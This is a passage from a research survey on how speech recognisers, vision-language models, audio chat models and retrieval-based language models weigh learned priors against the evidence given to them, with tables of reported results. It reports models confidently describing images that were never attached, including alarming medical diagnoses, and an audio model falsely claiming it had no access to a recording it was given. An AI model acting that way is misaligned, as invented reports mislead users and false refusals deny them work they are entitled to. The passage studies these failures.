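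WhisperX is a strong alternative to the projection method. It produced text on 5.2% of clips across the three non-speech collections, compared with 4.1% for gated projection, but its word error rate on clear audiobooks was 2.67%, compared with 6.17%. The researchers present projection's ability to work without an external detector as an advantage, but a developer who can run a detector would lose little by using WhisperX instead, at least on clearly voiced speech.

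### Is the fault in the encoder or the decoder?

Aparin and colleagues argue that invented text is not only a fault in the decoder, because steering the encoder reduces it. However, fixing an output by changing one part of a network doesn't show that this part was at fault. Pushing the encoder's vectors towards whatever the decoder treats as silence could suppress text even if the encoder had represented the sound accurately. Switching off decoder heads could also reduce inventions simply by making the decoder worse at producing text. The retrained heads are more informative, because the model invented much less text from city noise while its English accuracy barely changed. But this shows only that changing those heads is enough to reduce inventions, not that the heads caused them.

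Zolkepli's results also suggest that the attention heads are not the only place to intervene. Zolkepli trained small added matrices, called adapters, in both the encoder and the decoder of large-v3. Some versions had adapters only in the attention layers, while others also had them in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. When the training data included spoken versions of commonly invented phrases, adding the feed-forward adapters reduced invented text in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. Without those spoken phrases, adding them helped in only 7 of the 15. The training data therefore affects which parts of the network appear to matter.

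### Training on non-speech audio alone

Developers of commercial recognisers already train on non-speech audio, as NVIDIA did for Canary-1B-v2. In *Less is More* (2024), which introduced NVIDIA's first Canary model, this training reduced the spurious text the model produced from 95.6 to 70.8 characters per minute of non-speech audio.

Zolkepli tested for possible drawbacks of this kind of training. The quietest model in the comparison was a version of Whisper turbo that the developer Mesolitica had trained further for Malaysian languages, partly on non-speech audio. It wrote words on 16.7% of silent clips and 9.3% of clips with other non-speech sounds.

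Zolkepli also tested the models on 6,267 synthetic clips, in 83 languages, where phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", are actually spoken. The Malaysian model recovered 41.1% of the phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3 and 68.0% for the turbo model it was built on. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned a general prior against writing text, not how to detect silence.

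This comparison is not enough to support that conclusion, because specialising in Malaysian languages also made the model worse at other languages. On FLEURS, a multilingual collection of read speech, its character error rate in a typical language was 126%, compared with 7.8% for the original turbo model. A model can also do badly on the spoken phrases without being quiet. Mesolitica's other model, built on large-v2, wrote words for 76% of the non-speech sounds but recovered even fewer phrases, 31.3%.

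Besides omitting speech, the quiet model produced loops in about 1% of its transcripts. Excluding those transcripts reduced its word error rate on noisy speech from 58.7% to 25.6%, the best result in the comparison.

### Adding the same phrases spoken aloud

Zolkepli's main experiment trains 33 matched pairs of models, all starting from large-v3 to avoid comparing models with different histories. Both models in a pair have the same settings and train on non-speech audio with empty transcripts, Malay speech, and clips with repeated words. One model also trains on 22,845 synthetic clips of phrases from the list of inventions, each with its correct transcript. Its training data therefore includes examples where "thank you for watching" is wrong and examples where it is right, so the model has to use the audio to tell them apart.

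The pairs cover different training methods, learning rates and adapter sizes. An adapter's rank determines its size, and a higher rank allows larger changes to the model. The table shows three of the pairs, all with the same learning rate and adapters in the attention and feed-forward layers. The last column is the average character error rate over 58 languages.

| Model | Text on voice-free clips (%) | Spoken phrases recovered (%) | English WER (%) | Error rate, 58 languages (%) |
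|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9 | 69.8 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Rank 16, without spoken phrases | 97.9 | 58.5 | 3.6 | 53.7 |
| Rank 16, with spoken phrases | 61.1 | 81.0 | 3.5 | 38.5 |
| Rank 64, without spoken phrases | 15.0 | 51.1 | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| Rank 64, with spoken phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 | 4.1 | 39.8 |
| Rank 128, without spoken phrases | 7.1 | 29.2 | 11.3 | 83.9 |
| Rank 128, with spoken phrases | 24.1 | 81.6 | 4.7 | 46.4 |

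The voice-free clips are the 4,421 real recordings without speech from Zolkepli's pool of known failures, so they are harder than typical background sound.

Adding the spoken phrases reduced text on the voice-free clips in 31 of the 33 pairs and raised the share of phrases recovered in 32. The median changes were −11.8 and +18.6 percentage points. Without the spoken phrases, the models that kept their English word error rate at or below 4% still wrote words on 80% to 98% of the voice-free clips and recovered at most 60.2% of the spoken phrases, fewer than the original model did.

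Zolkepli picks the rank-64 model with spoken phrases as the best. It reduced the rate of invented words on the silent clips from 61.9% to 2.4%, or one clip out of 42, but still wrote words on 47.8% of the real voice-free recordings. The rank-64 pair is one of the two exceptions to the general result, because the model without the phrases wrote words on only 15.0% of those recordings. That model was quieter because it had become poor at transcribing speech. The rank-128 model with spoken phrases wrote text on half as many voice-free clips as Zolkepli's choice and recovered almost as many phrases, but made more errors in English and other languages. The better of these two models depends on which errors a user most needs to avoid.

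### What the training cost

The chosen model's word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, just above the 4% that Zolkepli describes as the limit for a model anyone would release.

All 66 trained models did worse than the original on the multilingual test. The best had an average error rate of 38.1%, compared with 30.5% for the original. The spoken phrases limited this damage in 31 of the 33 pairs but never removed it. The English error rate hardly changed in most models, so testing only in English would have missed the problem.

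It is less clear which languages suffered. Whisper already fails on some of them, and its character error rates of over 140% in Amharic, Khmer and Somali pull the average up. The original model's rate in a typical language was only 7.5%, but Zolkepli gives no such figure for the trained models. The average could have risen because error rates rose in the worst languages, in the easier ones, or in both.

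The experiment also doesn't show that the choice of phrases mattered. Adding them reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, and it added speech in many languages to a set whose other speech was mostly Malay. Zolkepli thinks the method works by changing the balance of the training set. Training a third set of models with the same number of ordinary sentences in the same languages, instead of the phrases, would show whether any varied speech has the same effect.

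The spoken phrases used for training and testing came from the same synthetic collection, so some of the improvement in recovery could come from learning how the synthetic voices sound. Testing the recogniser on recordings of real people saying the phrases would help check this.

### Counting both kinds of error

A test that uses only non-speech audio gives a perfect score to a recogniser that never writes anything. Such a test would rank *Calm-Whisper*'s fully retrained decoder, which failed completely on speech, above the version with three retrained heads. When Aparin and colleagues steered the first encoder layer of Whisper small, the rate of invented text fell to 0.9%, the lowest in their study, but the word error rate on clear audiobooks was 124%.

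When most of the test audio is speech, a detector can score well without distinguishing speech from non-speech. In the VAD benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, about three-quarters of the frames contained speech, so a detector that always answered "speech" would have had an F1 of 85.4%. A simple detector based on loudness scored about the same.

Training loss, the quantity that training reduces, can mislead in the same way. In Zolkepli's experiment, the median final loss was 0.32 without the spoken phrases and 0.62 with them, although the models with the higher loss were generally better. Empty transcripts are easy to predict, so a training set with more of them gives a lower loss.

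The better choice depends on both error rates and on how much of the audio contains speech. On average over the three non-speech collections, gated projection reduced the share of clips on which large-v3 wrote text by 43 percentage points, but it also discarded an extra 2.8% of clear speech clips. If these rates held in practice, the inventions gated projection prevented would outnumber the real utterances it discarded only if more than about 6% of the clips had no speech. In 1,000 clips of which 20 had no speech, it would prevent about 9 inventions and discard about 28 real utterances.

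## Do image and audio chat models report what is there or what they expect?

A chat model that answers questions about pictures usually joins an image encoder to a pretrained language model, much as a speech LLM joins a speech encoder to one. The encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network then converts these vectors into ones the language model can process like tokens. The language model processes them along with the question and writes the answer.

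Audio chat models follow the same plan with some variations, as *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Pengi combines the audio vectors with the text prompt and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Phi-4-Multimodal also keeps the language model fixed, but adds small trained adapters for each type of input. Kimi-Audio turns sound into both discrete tokens and continuous vectors.

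The prior in these models comes largely from the language model's pretraining, and no λ sets its weight against the picture or sound. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest that training could leave that weight too high because it rewards the model for answering questions about pictures correctly, even when the model can predict the answer from the question and general knowledge without using the picture. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the training.

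### One picture, two questions

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked five models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, what colour the object in the picture was and what colour that kind of object usually is. For the strawberry, the correct answers are blue and red.

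Recolouring the object lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points when the question was about the picture. Accuracy fell much more when the question was about the object's usual colour, because the models often named the colour in the picture instead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the question about the usual colour.

| Model | Normal picture | Recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|
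| Qwen-VL 3B | 95.1 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 95.7 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7 | 21.7 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7 | 32.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0 | 44.6 |

Here the evidence overrode the prior. A model that always named the visible colour would get every question about the picture right and every question about the usual colour wrong, so whether naming the visible colour is an error depends on the question. A picture of a blue strawberry is strong evidence about that strawberry but very weak evidence about strawberries in general, so a model should give it more weight when answering questions about the picture than when answering questions about the usual colour.

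A solid colour is much easier to make out than the number of legs on an animal, so the small drop on questions about the picture does not mean that priors rarely override the evidence.

### Measuring each model's own prior

Models can differ in what they expect to see, although tests with altered pictures often assume they all expect the same thing. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed with one another on fewer than 80% of such expectations. Its benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, therefore measures each model's prior separately. The benchmark has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are unusual but possible. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114, and the model has to say what he wrote.

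Ma and colleagues ask the model each four-option question twice, first without the picture and then with it. They drop the questions that the model answers correctly without the picture. The prior adherence rate is the percentage of the remaining questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

| Model | Prior adherence (%) | Correct with picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 |
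| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 63.2 | 28.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 59.5 | 32.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 72.1 | 21.5 |

For GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 87% and 90% of errors repeated the answer the model gave without the picture. If the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third would match that answer. The prior therefore largely determines which mistake these models make.

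As with the sound-alike phrases played to Whisper, this does not show that the models give the prior too much weight. Every scene in the benchmark is unusual, so expecting what is usual always leads to a wrong answer, even if it works well on everyday pictures.

Prior adherence mostly fell as models got larger in Ma and colleagues' results, although they write that it does not improve with scale. In all six families of open models, the largest model had a much lower rate than the smallest. The rate fell with every increase in size within a family, except that InternVL3's rose slightly, from 36.8% at 38 billion parameters to 37.0% at 78 billion.

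They also measure how far the picture shifts the model's probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct option, then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

visual information gain = log[p / (1 − p)] with the picture − log[p / (1 − p)] without it

This is the logarithm of the factor by which the picture multiplies the odds of the correct answer. If p rises from 2% to 60%, the odds rise by a factor of about 74, so the gain is 4.3. If p had started at 0.1%, the same gain would have raised it only to about 7%, and the model would probably still give its expected answer.

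For Qwen3-VL 8B the average gain was 10.6, a factor of about 42,000, yet the model kept its prior answer on 43% of the questions. Ma and colleagues found that larger models had more questions with very high gains but not consistently fewer with low ones, so depending on the question, they responded to the picture either strongly or barely at all.

Asking Qwen3-VL 8B to reason step by step raised its prior adherence from 42.7% to 47.7%. Further training on written descriptions of rare but real situations lowered adherence to 35.1%, and the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a general test of reasoning about pictures, stayed about the same. A method that penalised prior-driven answers during training lowered adherence to 32.1% but cut the MMMU-Pro score from 55.9% to 41.9%. This model lost useful knowledge along with the unwanted answers, much as the speech recognisers that stopped writing during silence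 then missed real speech.

### When the text suggests an answer

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a caption with one word missing. In their main example, the picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach," which on its own suggests volleyball.

They also asked yes-or-no questions to check whether the model could identify the relevant details, such as "Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are they playing volleyball?" Among the cases where the model answered all these questions correctly, they compared captions with a very strong prior to the rest. A prior counted as very strong if, without the picture, the model gave its own guess at least 99 times the probability of the correct word.

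All five models were less accurate when the prior was very strong, by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points. A model can therefore answer the questions about the details correctly and still fill in the wrong word, but this was uncommon. Accuracy with a very strong prior was between 89.9% and 95.6%. The largest gap comes from 10 errors in 99 cases with a very strong prior, compared with one in 43 with a weaker prior. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because the group with weaker priors can include captions that the model completes correctly from the text alone.

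Most errors that followed the text did not fit this pattern. When a model kept a wrong guess after receiving the picture, it usually failed the check on the misleading answer too. Four models passed that check in 16% to 30% of such cases, compared with 53% to 61% when the picture had corrected the guess. A model that filled in "volleyball" would often also confirm that the women were playing volleyball. It may have failed to match the sport to the right people, or the same prior may have influenced both answers.

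Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing their meaning. One caption described a woman holding a mushroom "up to her", meaning up to a girl, and they changed the phrase to "in front of her". Such changes could change the word the model filled in. They selected 100 pairs per model in which the rewording weakened the prior and the model still answered the checks correctly, so the results show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

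A misleading statement in the prompt can have a larger effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, gave four models of about 8 billion parameters a screenshot and asked them to locate an item on it. In some versions of the 1,257 tasks, the prompt also named an outdated location. Adding this misleading text made 4.1% to 33.5% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model and the wording, while adding irrelevant text made 1.5% to 3.7% wrong. Of the answers that became wrong with the misleading text, 69% to 99% gave the outdated location.

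The outdated location is part of the input, so the conflict is more between two pieces of evidence than between evidence and a learned prior. A prompt that states a location as fact also gives the model some reason to accept it. The experiment shows that text can outweigh a picture, but the text doesn't have to match anything the model learned in training.

### Where the prior enters the network

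Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching to find where the two sources of information affect the answer. They ran a model on the same recoloured picture with each of the two questions and saved its internal vectors at the position where it was about to answer. They then copied a vector from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed.

Swapping in vectors from the question about the picture changed half of the answers about the usual colour at a relatively early layer. The reverse swap reached the same rate 3 to 19 layers later, depending on the model. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that visual information takes effect first and that stored knowledge has to override it. The timing applies only to the last position in the prompt, so it leaves out earlier processing of the picture.

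The researchers also switched off the 8 to 24 attention heads in each model that had the strongest effect in the patching tests. Between 68% and 96% of the answers about the usual colour then changed to the visible colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture were reversed.

Patching heads and switching them off are causal tests, because they change the computation and measure the result. They show that the models need these heads to give the usual colour when the picture shows another. The heads' role is less certain, because the two runs used different questions. The heads might carry the instruction to answer about the usual case, while the knowledge comes from elsewhere. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that part of the asymmetry could come from the wording. When they selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, switching those heads off reversed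 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture.

The tests also cover only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, at most 83 of the 469 for Qwen-VL 3B. A second set of pictures, with conflicts such as a snowplough clearing sand, provided only 17 to 33 usable examples per model. Switching off heads changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on prior knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture.

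In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead locate the prior in the feed-forward layers. They analysed LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older model, on 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The model had answered 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly. They used the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the network into scores for words, as if it came from the final layer. They compared the scores before and after each component to see whether that component pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no".

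The attention layers together favoured the correct answer by an average of 1.2 points when the model was right and 0.8 when it was wrong. The feed-forward parts of layers 16 to 22 favoured the correct answer by 8.4 points when the model was right, but favoured the wrong answer by 3.5 points when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a language prior overriding the visual evidence.

This measurement is correlational and includes only 10 errors. It also does not distinguish a language prior from faulty visual processing, since either could make a feed-forward layer favour the wrong answer.

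Guo and colleagues also ran a causal test on LLaVA-1.5, reducing the feed-forward output of layer 18 by 60%. On the hardest yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 85.2% on one set of pictures but fell from 80.4% to 79.5% on another and from 81.5% to 81.1% on a third. The share of captions with invented objects fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. InstructBLIP improved more, with the share of mentioned objects that were invented falling from 38.5% to 14.0%. The effect on LLaVA-1.5 may be modest because the same layers also support correct answers, as the 8.4-point average suggests.

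The two accounts appear to conflict. Lietzow and colleagues found that feed-forward layers mattered less than attention heads, and in LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma no feed-forward layer met their criterion for promoting the switch between answers. But they studied how a model recalls a usual colour on request, whereas Guo and colleagues studied why it reports an object that is absent. Different parts of the network could be responsible for these two behaviours.

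Even a successful intervention may not identify the mechanism. Gong and colleagues removed part of the change that misleading text had made to the model's vectors, which corrected 60 of 66 errors caused by outdated locations. They chose which part to remove by comparing each misled run with a run of the same task containing irrelevant text. When they shuffled these pairs, the resulting directions described the change less well, but removing the part of the change along them still corrected 59 of the 66 errors.

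### Examples that make the unusual expected

A few worked examples in the prompt might bring out an ability that a model already has but its prior hides. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using pictures such as a three-legged peacock, which a model may say has two visible legs. They used five tasks: counting legs, naming colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, judging which way an object faces, and describing where one object is relative to another.

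With 16 examples in the prompt, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, scores on both kinds of picture should have risen about equally.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples make the models rely more on the picture. They also found that attention shifted from parts of the image associated with the animal's identity to parts associated with the correct answer. However, they balanced ordinary and altered pictures among the examples where possible, and a prompt in which half the animals have the wrong number of legs is good evidence that unusual animals are common in this test. The models may therefore have adopted a more suitable prior without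 giving the picture more weight relative to it. Examples with only ordinary pictures would help separate the two explanations. The counting results fit a changed prior, since both large models gained about 30 points on altered animals but lost 6 to 7 on ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the cause of the errors more directly by blocking the image vectors that a logit-lens-style method associated with the expected answer, such as those that decode to "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8% and Qwen3-VL 32B's by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of other image vectors at random helped less on every task. In these cases, part of the picture triggers the prior, much as a recording's acoustics can trigger a recogniser's expectations about a dataset.

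Examples helped little when the underlying ability was weak. Wang and colleagues tested counting on 450 images of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where knowledge of animals is irrelevant. The examples improved accuracy for some numbers of shapes and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. Fixing failures like these requires better visual processing, and weakening the prior would not help.

### Questions about a missing picture

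Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, without attaching the images. The right response was to point out that the image was missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmarks often use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

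The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. It diagnosed illness more often than it reported normal findings, and common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Published medical images often illustrate disease, which may explain this bias toward illness. A failed upload could produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

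Models can also answer many benchmark questions without the pictures. The table gives GPT-5.1's accuracy on three benchmarks. The last column includes only the questions that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro all failed without the picture, which make up about a quarter of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | No picture (%) | With picture (%) | With picture, remaining questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
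| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |

MicroVQA has up to five options per question, so random guessing would score about 20%, more than GPT-5.1's 15.4%. The remaining questions are those the model got wrong without the picture, so it can score below chance if it often repeats the same wrong answers when it has the picture. The selection also favours questions that are hard or have a wrong answer key, which would lower the score.

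A model that answers correctly without the picture may still use the picture when it has one, perhaps to confirm a guess that was already right. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without an image to label examples for a probe. It treats the label only as a proxy, because the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On test questions it had not trained on, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. A model can therefore score well on this benchmark using only the text of the questions, so a high score is weak evidence that it can interpret X-rays.

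GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said that there was no picture and asked for a best guess than when the picture was left out without comment. Benchmark designers often use such prompts to find questions that do not need a picture, so they probably miss some of these questions.

### Recordings without an answer

Zhao and colleagues asked 11 audio models what the speaker says in 192 recordings from HalluAudio that contain no intelligible speech. Ten of the models scored between 0% and 8.4%, including GPT-4o-Audio at 6.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.1%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

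Given one recording of noise, MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!" Both resemble the phrases Whisper produces for silent audio. GPT-4o-Audio produced a statement about rising tuition costs. Step-Audio-2 correctly reported white noise, although it scored only 1.6% on the task overall.

The low scores may overstate how often the models invent speech. For the same recording, the published list of errors includes "I don't know" from Kimi-Audio and "static" from Pengi, and neither is an invented transcript. It also includes a reply from Llama-Omni2 that it had no access to the recording, yet that model scored 99.93% on the task. That score is hard to explain unless the scoring usually accepted refusals. If it did, the score may reflect how often the model refuses more than how well it recognises noise.

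The models also tended to accept false assumptions in a question. When Zhao and colleagues asked what a woman said in a recording with no woman speaking, or the equivalent for a man, ten of the 11 models scored below 20%. Kimi-Audio scored 82.6%, but it did worse when asked whether a recording contained a particular sound. It answered 93.6% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 6.4% when the researchers randomly chose a sound that was absent. A model that says "yes" to almost everything would produce the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 88.0% and 98.2% on these two tasks, so not all audio chat models fail this way.

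Some models had the opposite fault and refused to answer questions they could have answered from the recording. When asked whether two voices overlapped, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that it had no access to audio files, although the recording was part of its input. Zhao and colleagues therefore report false refusals separately from wrong answers.

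## When does a language model trust its memory over the document it was given?

Many chat systems search for relevant documents before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The language model receives the retrieved passages along with the user's question. The passages are its evidence, what it learned in training is its prior, and a disagreement between the two is called a knowledge conflict. A document can be clear and still be false, so following the evidence is not always right.

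### How researchers build a conflict

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, set out the procedure in general terms:

1. Ask the model a question without a document and record its answer. This counts as its memory, even if it is wrong.
2. Write a document that contradicts the answer.
3. Give the model the document and the question together, and classify the new answer as memory, document or other.

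Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version of this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the accompanying passage says the United States declared war on Germany. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again, the model still answered "Germany". That answer counts as following memory, while "Taiwan" would have counted as following the document and anything else, such as "Japan", as other.

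The memorisation ratio summarises the results. It is the number of memory answers divided by the total of memory and document answers. Suppose a model gives 20 memory answers, 50 document answers and 30 others. The ratio is 20/70, or 29%, although the model failed to follow the document half the time. Some of the other answers may occur because editing damaged the passage. People picked out the intended answer 82% of the time in the edited passages, compared with 91% in the originals.

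For that study, the researchers trained versions of T5, an older language model, to answer questions from a passage. A model trained on search queries kept its original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news articles up to 75%. On familiar questions, the memorisation ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

Training explains much of this. A search program supplied the training passages, which did not always contain the answer, so the models had to learn to answer some questions from memory. When every training passage contained the answer, memorisation nearly disappeared. Adding edited passages to the training data also cut the memorisation ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Asadi and colleagues suspect a similar cause in image models, but the researchers studying language models tested it by changing the training.

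### Three regimes

Later studies disagree about whether models cling to memory or defer to documents. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that they tested three different situations:

- The model receives a document and a question, and nothing prompts it to give its own answer first. The quality of the document matters most.
- The model has already answered and then receives a document that contradicts it. How well it learned the fact matters most.
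- The instructions specify which source to use, and this outweighs the other factors.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 facts, such as who directed a film, using a one-sentence document that gave a false answer for each fact. The table shows how often each model answered correctly without a document, then how often it adopted the false answer in three conditions. The last column covers 100 of the facts and excludes answers that matched neither source.

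| Model | Correct, no document | Document alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When given only a document and a question, four of the five models adopted the document's false answer at least 96% of the time. They knew only 40% to 62% of the answers, so they often had no correct memory that conflicted with the document. When told to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time.

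The prompts make it hard to separate the regimes cleanly. In the second situation, the prompt also included a notice that a new source disagreed. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when the prompt was a single message with a reminder of its earlier answer but no such notice. The instruction to use the model's own knowledge also came with a warning that the document might contain errors, which is a reason to distrust the document. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the documents, so the claim about the first regime rests on comparisons between other studies.

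### How well the model knows the fact

Wikipedia page views are a stand-in for how often a fact appeared in training. When GPT-5.5 had answered first, it adopted the false answer for 94.6% of the subjects with the fewest page views and 71.0% of those with the most. Llama's rates were 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini's hardly differed between the two groups. Bae and colleagues found a larger gap between two kinds of fact, with Llama 3 8B keeping its remembered answer 99% of the time for world capitals but only 9% of the time for Olympic gold medallists.

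Models do not always trust their memory more on frequently mentioned subjects. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Only 17 of the models favoured memory more for frequently mentioned countries. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not, possibly because it had seen so much text that it learned even obscure capitals thoroughly.

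Larger models generally answered from memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of memory answers. This is partly because small models have memorized less. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflicting document, so their agreement with a false document reveals little about how they weigh the two sources.

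How often a fact changes can also matter. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models resisted documents more when the fact changes over time or is disputed. This is a problem for keeping answers up to date, because the facts that change are the ones that need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but most of the facts in that study, such as a film's director, are stable.

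### Plausibility and wording

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied how plausibly a passage contradicted a model's existing belief. If a model believes that debris from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible passage might attribute them to a dance party. They told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's earlier belief. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible and 33.7% when it was plausible.

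GPT-5.5 resisted documents far better in Jeripity Venkata's test than GPT-5.2 did in Sun and colleagues' test, under the same kind of instruction. Much of the difference probably comes from the documents. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with randomly chosen false answers, while Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer. GPT-5.2 may therefore have had good reason to change its answer, even though doing so broke the instruction.

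The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, did not fully work either. GPT-5.2 then scored about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its memory. Copying a sentence from the passage was much easier, and contradictions had little effect on performance.

In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, replacing the single false statement with a longer, coherent passage supporting the same false answer also made all 31 models more likely to give the document's answer. But some changes that added no evidence also had large effects. For Pythia 2.8B, inserting an unrelated passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of document answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, unrelated text often lowered that rate. Rephrasing the question as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of memory answers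 by up to 95 percentage points. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how a model weighs memory against documents in general.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 3,462 false claims, worded in 19 ways. A model counted as persuaded only if it accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The more persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority, formal language and sentences addressed to a child. Questions, claims with "might" and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive.

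Some of these differences are reasonable, because "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is weaker evidence than a citation of a reference book. But a tone suited to a child adds no evidence. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also persuasive by this measure, though a model may answer within the supposition without accepting the claim.

Tests that use artificial documents can also overstate how often models reject the evidence they are given. Augenstein reports that models reject real retrieved documents less often than artificial ones, and that they make more use of fact-checking sources, probably because these are direct and assertive.

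### Outdated programming libraries

Software libraries create real conflicts because developers rename or remove functions after a model's training ends. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Asaduzzaman and Tian, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 real updates to eight Python libraries. Without comprehensive documentation, an average of 42.55% of the generated programs ran in the updated environment. With structured documentation and larger models, the rate rose to only 66.36%. Outdated patterns persisted even when the prompt described the update. Programs can also fail for other reasons, so these rates do not show exactly how often memory overrode the prompt.

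Bae and colleagues instead invented the changes, for example by telling Llama 3 models that Python had removed an operator. The models mostly kept using what the prompt had ruled out, especially when it was an operator. This resistance is partly reasonable, because a programmer would also doubt that Python had dropped a basic operator. It is harder to defend when the prompt described an imaginary language "like Python", where the stated rule holds by definition.

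### Heads that change sides

If separate parts of a model promoted answers from memory and answers from the document, a developer could choose which source the model follows by switching off one part. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads" and "context heads" among the attention heads in the middle and later layers, and proposed that each kind might promote answers from only one source.

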